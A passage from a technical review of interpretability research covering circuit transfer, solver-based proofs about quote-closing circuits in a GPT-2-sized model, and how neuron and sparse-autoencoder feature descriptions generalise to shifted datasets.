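To measure specificity, they ablate the task's own circuit and record how far accuracy drops on held-out prompts. They then do the same with the circuits of the other five tasks. The *specificity gap* is the drop from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the others.

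| Parts of the circuit | Median reuse | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | Gap of 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | Own circuit does far more damage than others |

These results come from EAP-IG. A second attribution method gave a similar pattern, with a gap of 5.4 points for heads and blocks. The pattern is mostly due to the MLP blocks, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. A block contains thousands of neurons and serves many tasks, so removing it does widespread damage. Individual neurons are more specialised, but different prompts within a task use different ones.

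This result can be consistent with the mixing experiment, where circuits for addition and entity binding failed on each other's task. Rai and colleagues test whether the selected edges are enough without the rest, while Li and Subramani test how much the model depends on the selected components. Two tasks can both depend on an MLP block and still need it to receive and send different information.

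Overlap between circuits can depend more on the method than on the task. With EAP-IG, circuits of heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while circuits that the two attribution methods found for the same task had an index of only 0.23. High overlap may therefore mean that a method tends to select the same highly active components whatever the task.

### Circuit stability and the model's own generalisation

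*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes using differences between circuits to predict where the model itself will fail. The idea is that a model with one general method for addition should use it for numbers of any length. If it uses a different method for each length, it will eventually be given a length for which it has no method.

Sun defines a *soft circuit*, which scores every edge instead of using a cut-off to decide which edges belong to the circuit. An edge's score is the average change in performance when that edge alone is ablated. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the edges by score in each and computes Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical. A model is *ε-circuit stable* if the average correlation between randomly chosen subtasks exceeds ε for every way of dividing the task under consideration.

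Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, a model with more than 79,000 edges. The 64 subtasks covered every combination of one to eight digits in each number. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families, such as sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number. The order of the numbers doesn't change the answer, but the model's accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20 percentage points when a longer and a shorter number were swapped. The separate families are therefore consistent with a real weakness in the model.

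The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and 80% of the families emerge between 0.58 and 0.79, so the chosen value is where the count starts to rise steeply. A rank correlation also gives the order of thousands of unimportant edges as much influence as the order of the important ones, and noise in the unimportant edges could lower it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* raises the more basic objection that Sun did not test whether the structural differences between subtasks affect function. The drop in accuracy does not show that the model uses separate mechanisms for the subtasks, because a single mechanism could also work less well when the second number is longer. Swapping circuits between the families would help to distinguish these possibilities.

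### From transfer to mechanism

Structural overlap between two circuits is a poor predictor of whether each works on the other's prompts. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from different frequency bands had a Jaccard index of 0.366 and mostly worked on each other's prompts. In Llama, circuits for first-item and eighth-item questions had a higher index, 0.45, but neither transferred. The studies use different search methods and circuit sizes, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they show that low overlap does not necessarily mean a different mechanism. Even two circuits that Rai and colleagues found on separate halves of the same variant had an index of only 0.58.

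The two studies' conclusions are compatible because the studies changed different things. Changing word frequency doesn't affect the form of the prompt or the position of the answer. Asking about the eighth item instead of the first does change the answer's position, so there is more reason to expect a change in how the model finds it.

A fair test of whether two variants share a mechanism would combine features of both designs. Researchers would search for a circuit several times on each variant, then compare transfer between variants with transfer between repeated searches on the same variant. They would keep only the selected edges and count a score well above 1 as a failure. If the circuits still failed in both directions, and by more than circuits from repeated searches do, it would be reasonable to conclude that the variants use separate mechanisms. However, the circuits might also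 fail because they are too small and leave out edges that both variants need.

Successful transfer in both directions would be harder to interpret. When Rai and colleagues randomly divided their mixture of name-completion and sequence-completion prompts into groups, each group contained both tasks. The circuit from each group worked on the other groups' prompts because all the circuits contained the same two mechanisms.

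## Proof on a declared domain and counterexamples outside it

A held-out test can put a likely upper bound on how often a circuit fails, but it can't rule out failure on an untested prompt. If the declared domain is finite, or simple enough to describe mathematically, researchers can sometimes prove that the circuit works on every input in it. Such a proof doesn't show whether the circuit works on inputs outside the domain.

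### How a solver checks a circuit

The usual tool for small circuits is an *SMT solver* (for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. Given the conditions that x is a whole number, x > 3 and x < 5, it returns x = 4. If the last condition is x < 4 instead, it proves that no such number exists. To check a circuit, researchers write its computation as conditions that link the prompt to the output, then add the condition that the output is wrong. The solver either returns a prompt that satisfies all the conditions, which is a counterexample, or proves that the domain contains none. Sometimes it can do neither and returns "unknown".

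Somani, an independent researcher whose paper is a single-author preprint, applies this to circuits that close quotation marks and brackets. Let D be the declared domain and T the set of candidate tokens, which for quotation marks are the single and the double mark. Let F_t(x) be the logit that a model or circuit F gives token t on prompt x. The decision is

d(F, x) = the token t in T with the highest F_t(x).

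Let P be a short program that states the expected answer, such as "the mark that matches the one still open". For a circuit C, the solver receives the question

is there an x in D with d(C, x) ≠ P(x)?

The solver checks whether C and P disagree on any prompt in D. If it answers yes, it also supplies a prompt on which they disagree. A no means that C agrees with P on all of D.

This decision compares only two tokens out of the tens of thousands in the vocabulary. The circuit passes if it ranks the right closing mark above the wrong one, even if it ranks a comma above both. The solver also uses a copy of the circuit with exact fractions, while a real model rounds its numbers. In Somani's largest experiment, the logits of the two versions differed by at most about one hundred-millionth.

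He first tried the method on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, where each task had only 128 possible inputs. The proofs succeeded, but he points out that running all 128 inputs would have settled whether the circuit agrees with the program. A direct proof was infeasible for a model the size of GPT-2. An attention head multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the prompt, so the conditions contain products of unknowns, which solvers handle badly.

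### Three rounds of fresh prompts

Before attempting a proof at that size, Somani searched for circuits in the usual way and tested them on new prompts. He discarded his pilot data, which consisted of 16 repeated templates, then ran three rounds with prompts from a generator that does not depend on the model's outputs. He tested each selected circuit once on a fresh set, then added that set to the development data for the next round.

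| Round | Prompts used to select the circuits | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

Each row of the bracket results describes a different circuit, so the apparent steady improvement is not improvement in a single circuit. The circuit that was right on all 512 prompts has 340 edges and 158 nodes, including all 144 of the model's attention heads. Those heads plus 12 MLP layers, an input and an output also total 158, so the search apparently discarded no components. Such a circuit reproduces the model's decisions without narrowing down which components matter. The quote circuit in round C had only 17 edges and was wrong on one prompt, which called for a double quotation mark.

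Somani had also changed the selection rule before round C. The new rule chose the circuit with the largest minimum margin of victory and broke ties by choosing the one with the fewest edges. The perfect bracket score therefore reflects both more data and a rule that gave less priority to small circuits.

Both tasks need much the same algorithm, which is to find the opening symbol and copy its type. Somani concludes that the circuits differ in size because of how this model distributes the two behaviours, not because one task is harder. That is plausible, although a different search method might find a smaller bracket circuit in the same model.

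### From finding a circuit to building one

After round C, Somani stopped searching for a small circuit that was always right. He instead set out to modify the model so that it contained a circuit he could prove correct on a new domain, D. This domain is a list of 1,280 prompts, combining the 768 development prompts and the 512 test prompts from round C. Half call for a single mark and half for a double one. He held no prompts back and does not claim that the result extends beyond the list.

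The quote circuit relied on two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0. He replaced the attention calculation in each with a short program that chooses which tokens to attend to by their identity and position. This removes the products of unknowns that had blocked the proof. (The model already differed from the original GPT-2 in several ways that simplify the mathematics, including the removal of its normalisation layers.)

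Retraining the whole model around these programs gave the right answers but did not make the model depend on the programs. Deleting both changed no decisions, because the model had another way to reach the answer. It already had this alternative before the retraining, when ablating both heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correct.

He therefore went back to the model as it was before retraining, froze every parameter outside the two heads and trained only parameters within them. Deleting the heads then removes everything that changed in training, so the training cannot have created a new way around them. The full model and the circuit were now each right on all 1,280 prompts. A new search on these prompts dropped head 9.0 and left a circuit with three edges:

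embedding → MLP 0 → head 7.11 → output.

The layout resembles the string-closing circuit from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, although Somani presents this only as a similarity in structure.

The proof took 67 seconds for the whole list, and the solver's search took no measurable time. Once the prompt is fixed and a program controls the attention, the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic, so in practice the proof consists of 1,280 exact calculations.

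### The four properties

Somani proves four properties of the three-edge circuit. In the table, E is the circuit's set of edges, and C − e is the circuit with edge e deleted. R(x, x′) means that the prompts x and x′ differ only in ways that should not matter, such as the text inside the quotation marks. The circuit's final residual stream is r(x), and G converts it into a decision.

| Property | In words | In symbols |
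|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | The circuit gives the program's answer on every prompt | for all x in D: d(C, x) = P(x) |
| Content invariance | Changing irrelevant content does not change the answer | for all x, x′ in D: if R(x, x′), then d(C, x) = d(C, x′) |
| Edge necessity | Deleting any one edge changes the answer on at least one prompt | for every e in E, there is an x in D: d(C, x) ≠ d(C − e, x) |
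| Robustness | Small changes to the final residual stream do not change the answer | for all x in D and all η with entries between −ε and ε: G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)) |

The second property adds little to the first. If the program's output does not depend on the irrelevant content, P(x) equals P(x′), and a circuit whose output always matches the program's cannot depend on that content either.

To test whether each edge is necessary, Somani found 640 prompts per edge on which deleting that edge changes the answer. One would expect this from a chain, because cutting any link separates the output from the prompt. The circuit then presumably gives the same answer to every prompt and is wrong on half of the list.

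In general, edge necessity does not mean that a circuit is as small as possible. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, in which the right answer is always x₂. The circuit combines three components, which output x₂, x₁ and x₁, with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit outputs x₂. Deleting any one component breaks the circuit, but deleting both copies of x₁ leaves the x₂ component, which is correct alone. This cannot happen in Somani's chain, where every deletion cuts the only path.

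Robustness is the only one of the four properties that covers infinitely many cases, so running the listed prompts could not establish it. The proof is short because the model has no normalisation layer before its output. The difference between the two candidate logits is then a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, plus a constant. If w₁, w₂, … are the weights, changing every entry by at most ε changes the difference by at most ε times the sum of their absolute values. The decision on prompt x therefore cannot flip as long as ε is below

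radius(x) = size of the logit difference on x / (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

Somani set ε at 0.01 in advance. The smallest radius on the list was about 0.015 and the median about 0.023. These limits apply to numbers inside the model, and nothing connects them to particular changes in a prompt's wording.

### A proof about the circuit and a claim about the model

A proof that C agrees with P explains the model M only if C also agrees with M. The argument has two steps:

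P(x) = d(C, x) and d(C, x) = d(M, x), for all x in D.

Both hold on the list in the modified model. Somani proved the first and measured the second by running the prompts. He does not claim that the unmodified model contains a three-edge circuit or that its attention heads carry out his program.

Even in the modified model, deleting both program heads leaves 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correct, so the circuit is not the only route to the answer. The proof shows that the circuit can do the task on this list by itself, but the intact model needs those heads for only 24 of the prompts.

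A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, raises a more general concern about pruned circuits. It notes that earlier studies got good performance on vision tasks by applying similar methods to networks with random weights. Pruning can thus produce a circuit that performs a task even though the original network did not. A solver could prove correct statements about such a circuit that explain nothing about the original network.

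### What a counterexample establishes

Somani reports two counterexamples, one inside the domain of the claim it tests and one outside.

The first comes from a separate method that leaves the circuit unchanged. He trains a small network, called a *surrogate*, to copy a circuit's outputs on a limited set of abstract inputs. He then searches for a short program that gives the same outputs and uses the solver to check whether the program and the surrogate ever disagree. For a quote circuit taken from a weight-sparse model, the program matched every example used to fit or select it, but the solver found the input [!, ", !], on which the program outputs a double quote mark and both the circuit and the surrogate output a single one.

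The program was supposed to describe the circuit on every input in the domain, including this one, so this input refutes the claim no matter how many other examples the program matched. If one reads the symbols literally, the program's answer is more sensible than the circuit's, since the open mark is double, but an accurate description of the circuit has to reproduce its mistakes too. Somani concludes that the failure rules out the family of program templates he searched, though another kind of program might still fit.

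The second counterexample concerns the circuit proved correct on 1,280 prompts. The solver found that this circuit fails on a synthetic input from an older test domain, in which inputs had at most three tokens. The proof covers only the 1,280 prompts, and this input is not one of them, so the failure does not reveal an error in the proof.

The counterexample x₀ refutes every broader version of the claim whose domain includes it. The circuit therefore does not close quotation marks correctly on all inputs, or on all short synthetic ones. Anyone who wants to extend the claim must either state a rule that excludes x₀ or change the circuit.

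A single failure found by a solver does not show how often an explanation fails, because the solver may return one whether there are a million or only one. To estimate a failure rate, researchers need to draw inputs at random from a stated source. If the broader domain is small enough for the solver, they could also count the failures by repeating the query and excluding those already found.

One failure also does not show which other inputs will fail. The short synthetic input presumably differs from the listed prompts in wording as well as length, and either difference could have caused the failure. One way to find out would be to shorten a listed prompt one token at a time and see whether the answer changes.

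Anyone reporting a counterexample also has to say whether the circuit failed to agree with the program or with the full model. If the circuit disagrees with the program outside D, it may still match the model, because the model may give the same wrong answer. The opposite happened on the name-completion prompts that repeat both names, where the circuit stayed accurate but no longer matched the model.

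### Shrinking the domain until the claim is true

One objection to proofs of this kind is that researchers can make any claim true by choosing a small enough domain. They can run the circuit, delete every prompt on which it fails, and declare the remaining prompts to be D. The statement "the circuit works on D" is then true by construction, and a solver will confirm it.

The change of claim after round C has something in common with this. Small circuits had repeatedly failed on a few new prompts, and Somani responded by giving up any claim about new prompts. However, he kept the one listed prompt that the 17-edge circuit got wrong, and adjusted the model until it got every listed prompt right. Because of that adjustment, the perfect score is still weak evidence about quote closing in general.

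One reply to the objection is to fix the domain in advance. Somani published a hash of the prompt set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the set. The hash would expose a later deletion, but it would not stop a researcher from choosing easy prompts at the start. Somani's generator reduces this risk because it selected prompts without using the model's outputs.

A fresh test set is irrelevant to a claim about 1,280 listed prompts, since the proof already covers all of them. But it would test whether the circuit works on other prompts from the same generator. Somani could have drawn 512 more and run the finished circuit on them. If it had passed them all, the limit of about 0.6% calculated earlier would have applied to its failure rate on prompts from that generator. Without such a test, nobody can say whether the three-edge circuit does better on new prompts than the 17-edge circuit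 that failed once in 512.

Publishing the known counterexample, as he did, also makes it harder to read too much into the proof. Readers may still assume that a single example is the only one, so a report is more useful if it also includes where the researchers searched and how many failures they found.

The hardest reply to carry out is to state how much of the task the domain covers. A percentage makes no sense for quote closing, because there is no limit to the number of possible texts with an open quotation mark. Researchers can instead describe what varies across the domain and what stays constant. Somani's records include the templates, the position of the opening mark and the range of prompt lengths. Researchers should also say which parts of the original problem remain unproved, which here include bracket closing in the GPT-2-sized model.

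These measures let readers distinguish a domain chosen for reasons independent of the result from one that consists of whatever happened to work, although they cannot make a narrow claim broad. A proof over an independently chosen domain can be useful even if the domain is small.

### Covering a whole task

A domain can be defined without listing its inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove results about every possible input to a toy task, in which the model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 small transformers on the task, each with one attention head and no MLP layers.

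The simplest proof is to run a model on all 16.8 million inputs. This gives its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but the computation required grows steeply with input length. Gross and colleagues used an explanation of the model to shorten the proof. The head attends exponentially more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers, in the worst possible order, because the results for the rest follow from these.

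If the explanation leaves out part of the model, the proof assumes that this part behaves in whatever way lowers accuracy the most. The proof therefore guarantees a minimum accuracy, which may be well below the true accuracy.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average over models | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Sequences of at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
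| Shorter proof using more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes the method for judging explanations from any source, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee. With a vague or wrong explanation, the proof has to apply the worst-case assumption to more of the model.

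The domain here is the entire task, so domain shrinking is not a concern, but the task and the model are both tiny. Gross and colleagues also identify an obstacle to applying this approach to larger models. Each component contains some activity that looks like noise. If researchers don't know how these small errors combine, they have to assume that they all add up in the worst way, and after a few components the guaranteed accuracy can fall to a useless level.

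The guarantee also differs from Somani's in allowing some failures. It sets a minimum for the model's average accuracy over the task, while his proof allows no failures on the list.

### Small changes to the inputs

Hadad and colleagues start from listed inputs and extend the guarantee to a small region around each one. Let f_C and f_G be the outputs of the circuit and the full model. For a set Z made up of all inputs within a distance ε of any listed input, they prove that

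for all z in Z: ‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest difference they are willing to accept. Unlike a program that states the right answer, this compares the circuit with the model directly, so it also covers inputs on which the model is wrong. To check it, they join a copy of the circuit to the full model, feed both the same input and use a neural network verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

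The experiments used small image classifiers, because a verifier can handle only small networks and an image can change by tiny amounts. They compared two versions of a greedy search that removes components one by one. The first version removed a component if the circuit still matched the model on sampled images. The second removed a component only if the verifier proved a match throughout the region.

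| Images | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, proved | Mean time for the proved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

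The circuits from the second search all match throughout the region because the search required it. The more informative result is that many of the sampled circuits do not, even though adding an average of one to three components fixed them. The standard is strict, since a circuit fails if it exceeds the tolerance at a single point in the region. A failure rate of 80% therefore means that 80% of the circuits fail somewhere in the region, not that they misbehave on 80% of slightly altered images.

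Hadad and colleagues apply the same idea to ablation, which replaces the values of components outside the circuit. They require the circuit to match the model for every set of replacement values that inputs in a small region could produce, not just for zeros or one set of averages. This makes the explanation less dependent on one arbitrary choice of replacement. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this requirement, depending on the dataset and method.

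Applying the input guarantee to language models would raise a further difficulty because text consists of separate tokens. If the numbers representing a token change slightly, they usually no longer correspond to any token. A proof about all small changes to those numbers might therefore cover only the original sentence.

### Changes to the discovery set

Anani and colleagues guarantee that changing up to r discovery prompts will not alter any certified decision to keep or exclude a component. They applied their method to GPT-2 small and the image classifiers ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, which are much larger than the models Hadad and colleagues used.

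The value of r was usually 1 for images, but ranged from 8 to 59 for GPT-2 small with 100 discovery prompts per task. The largest values come from deleting each prompt with 99% probability before every search. This leaves one prompt on average and none about 37% of the time, so these values depend on how the method handles an empty subset.

A very large r is also not obviously desirable. Suppose two tasks have 100 discovery prompts each, and researchers find both circuits with the same settings and r = 50. A dataset with 50 of the prompts from each task is within 50 replacements of both originals. The guarantee then requires the majority decision on the mixed dataset to match every certified decision for both tasks, so no component could be certified as part of one circuit and as absent from the other, even if the tasks used different mechanisms.

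Anani and colleagues also tested the certified circuits on new and altered inputs. They made name completion harder by adding distracting clauses, such as one in which Elizabeth "repeatedly asked Allison about the necklace". The certified circuit was right on 91% of these prompts and an ordinary circuit on 85%. However, they report results for the circuit size and certification settings that scored best on each test set, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

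GPT-2 small was right on only 79% of the altered prompts, so the certified circuit's accuracy was further from the model's than the ordinary circuit's was. The gap between circuit and model was far larger on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because image classifiers get them wrong. ResNet-101 was right on 7% of them, while the certified circuits were right on 94%. This is partly because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. The scores may show that certification isolates components useful for recognising a class, but they do not show that the circuits explain what the model does with these photographs, since on most of them the circuit is right and the model is wrong.

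## Explanations tested on ordinary text and shifted datasets

Somani could list every prompt his proof covers, but many explanations have no such list. They are short descriptions, such as "active on song titles", of a single neuron, a feature from a sparse autoencoder, or a *direction* (a weighted combination of neurons). Researchers usually write these descriptions after reading example texts from a large corpus. They seldom say which texts a description covers, so readers may assume that it holds for any text.

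### How to score a description

To describe a neuron, researchers run the model on a corpus, collect the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and look for what these texts have in common. Language models now often do this work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use what they call an explainer-simulator setup to write and score descriptions. In a typical setup of this kind, the explainer writes a description from some of the texts. The simulator then sees only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of other texts. A common score is

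score = correlation between predicted and actual activation,

which is 1 if the two rise and fall together and about 0 if the description is no help.

This is a held-out test, because the explainer never saw the test texts. But researchers usually take those texts from the same corpus and often choose them for their high activation. Both choices can hide a wrong description.

Suppose a neuron responds to any phrase in quotation marks, and the corpus consists of questions about music, where nearly every quoted phrase is a song title. The description "song titles" would score well on new questions from that corpus but fail on court reports.

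Testing an explanation only on texts that strongly activate a neuron can hide that the explanation is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to songs by one band. Every text that strongly activates it mentions a song, so the explanation "song titles" looks right. Texts about other bands' songs would reveal the error, but they don't activate the neuron, so the test doesn't include them. Adding random texts helps only a little, because few of them mention songs. To find the error, researchers need to search for texts that fit the explanation and check whether the neuron is active on them.

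Averages over many features can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, warned in 2025 that the usual average gives a rare feature as much weight as one that is active all the time. Suppose 990 rare features score 0.8, ten common ones score 0.1, and the common ones account for half of all activity. The plain average is 0.79, but the average weighted by frequency is 0.45.

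Even an explanation with a perfect score describes only when a neuron is active, not how the model uses it. Arora and colleagues therefore also use gradients to estimate which inputs drive a feature and which outputs it affects.

### One neuron, three meanings

An early study showed how much a description can depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a 2018 language model, taking the 768 neurons of its final layer as its representation of a sentence. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences they quote from three of the datasets have these themes:

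| Dataset | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket or bag |

Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons but in only four of the 29 sets of random sentences, so they were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. Yet neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the datasets. The 25 sets cover all four datasets, so this average probably rests on fewer than 25 neurons. The annotators found patterns about as often for random directions (27 of 33 sets), although there is no reason to expect such directions to encode a concept.

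Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar representations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, which a simple classifier could tell apart, so the same direction leads to a different cluster of sentences in each dataset. A held-out test on new Quora questions would probably have missed this, because the new questions would come from the same region.

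Some directions had a more general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23–30% of neuron-token pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. That is still well above the roughly 0.5% expected if the datasets were unrelated.

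They recommended testing interpretations on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly follows this advice by using prompts from at least two sections of a mixed corpus. It examines neurons that promote one particular next token, which should be less prone to the illusion, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

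### Sparse-autoencoder features on new datasets

Researchers hoped that the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would have clearer meanings than neurons. If so, a few relevant features might make a good *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used only the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines used the raw activations and ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks.

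They scored probes by *AUC*, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. SAE probes beat the baselines on only about 2% of the datasets. This share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token in a text instead of just the last, but fell to 8.7% once the baselines could too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they found a stronger baseline.

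For eight tasks, the researchers also tested the probes on 300 examples from a shifted dataset, such as translations or examples with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers tried the phrase "living room" in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. The description is therefore accurate for English but not for every language.

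The SAE probes might instead have failed because some of their features were irrelevant and happened to correlate with the answer in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance and kept only the top-ranked one. This raised AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the drop they were trying to explain.

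These AUCs measure how well a feature classifies texts, not whether its description is true. The same study includes several cases where the two come apart:

| What the feature classifies | AUC | What the feature supposedly responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Headlines from Barack Obama's presidency | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often mathematical |
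| Text by ChatGPT or by a person | 0.82 | Full stops and other punctuation |

The Italy feature is an excellent classifier, but its description is wrong. The punctuation feature has a plausible description, but it classifies well only because the ChatGPT texts in this dataset end with a full stop more often than the other texts. It would probably fail on a dataset without that difference, even though its description would be just as accurate.

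Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept, whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They selected features from Gemma 2 using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. The best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear probe. Results varied widely on other datasets. Some features did as well as the linear probe on a dataset of similar questions, and both methods did well on equations with a missing variable. The features did badly on yes/no questions, while the linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities.

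Some features worked well on the yes/no questions and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD did not select them. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature elsewhere. This suggests that part of the problem is choosing features on one dataset.

### Google DeepMind's negative results and the replies

Smith and colleagues chose a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They expected SAE probes to generalise better than linear probes, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to pick up accidental correlations.

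They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, combining harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful prompts included *jailbreaks*, text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The 3,850 shifted test prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks that the probes had not seen in training. The results were the opposite of what the team had expected:

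| Probe | Familiar prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of about 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit the training set | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes performed worse than probes on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on shifted ones. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered little on familiar prompts but more on shifted ones, much like the simplified attention heads in small models.

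The comparison slightly favours the linear probe, because the team had used SAE features to find flaws in the training data, such as questions appearing only in the harmless set, and removed some of them for both kinds of probe. An AUC of 0.999 also leaves almost no room for improvement. Smith and colleagues still decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of similar results elsewhere. They continue to consider SAEs useful for exploring data and generating hypotheses.

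Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment does not test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. Even a perfect SAE might not yield probes that generalise better, because that also requires the target to depend on only a few concepts. He thinks the test would be fairer if people used their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe may use. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a large gap still means the SAE failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE is poor.

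Marks is right that the result provides little evidence about whether any particular feature description is true. But it weakens the case for relying on current SAE features to classify unfamiliar inputs.

Work from 2026 tries to locate the fault. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, start from the common assumption that a model's activations y are a weighted sum of concepts,

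y ≈ Wz,

where z lists how active each concept is, with most entries zero, and each column of W is the direction for one concept. An SAE has to learn W and also an encoder that estimates z from y in a single step. In synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on some combinations of concepts and tested them on new combinations of the same concepts, where the SAEs did badly.

They then replaced the encoder with a slower method that solves for z separately on each input. This method recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it used the true W, even in new combinations, but it did not close the gap when it used the SAE's W. The main problem was therefore the directions the SAE had learned.

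Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test. Both results suggest that better training might help. But nobody knows the true W of a real language model, or whether its activations follow this equation closely enough. In Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the slower method with its own learned directions classified better than SAEs on all eight datasets they tried. This does not show that the directions are the model's own concepts.

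### Predicting when the model will be wrong

The most encouraging results on shifted data come from the method of Huang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, which uses the key variables of a known mechanism to predict whether a model's answer is correct. For name completion, the key variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method, which they call *counterfactual simulation*, works as follows:

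1. On ordinary prompts, find the directions in the residual stream that encode the variable. Swapping these directions between two prompts should change the answer in the way the mechanism implies.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record its answer and the variable's value.
3. Copy that value into several ordinary prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model chose the first name on the new prompt, it should now choose the first name on these prompts too.
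4. Use the share of prompts on which it does so as the score. A high score predicts that the answer to the new prompt is correct.

They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks, each with two kinds of shift, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. One baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it gave its own answer. Another was a linear probe trained to predict whether an answer was correct from the activations at the last prompt token. The table gives AUCs for four of the ten shifted tests, using the best version of the confidence score for each.

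| Task and shift | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name completion, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distractor | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifted tests, but it was not always the best on familiar prompts. On familiar prompts for the price task, the last-token probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, so anyone choosing by in-domain results would have picked the method that did much worse after the shift.

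The location of a variable transferred to the new prompts, but the results do not show that the mechanism operates on all of them. The method relies on the mechanism sometimes failing on these prompts, because it uses a failure as the sign that the answer is wrong. Researchers can therefore use the method to check whether an explanation still applies to each prompt.

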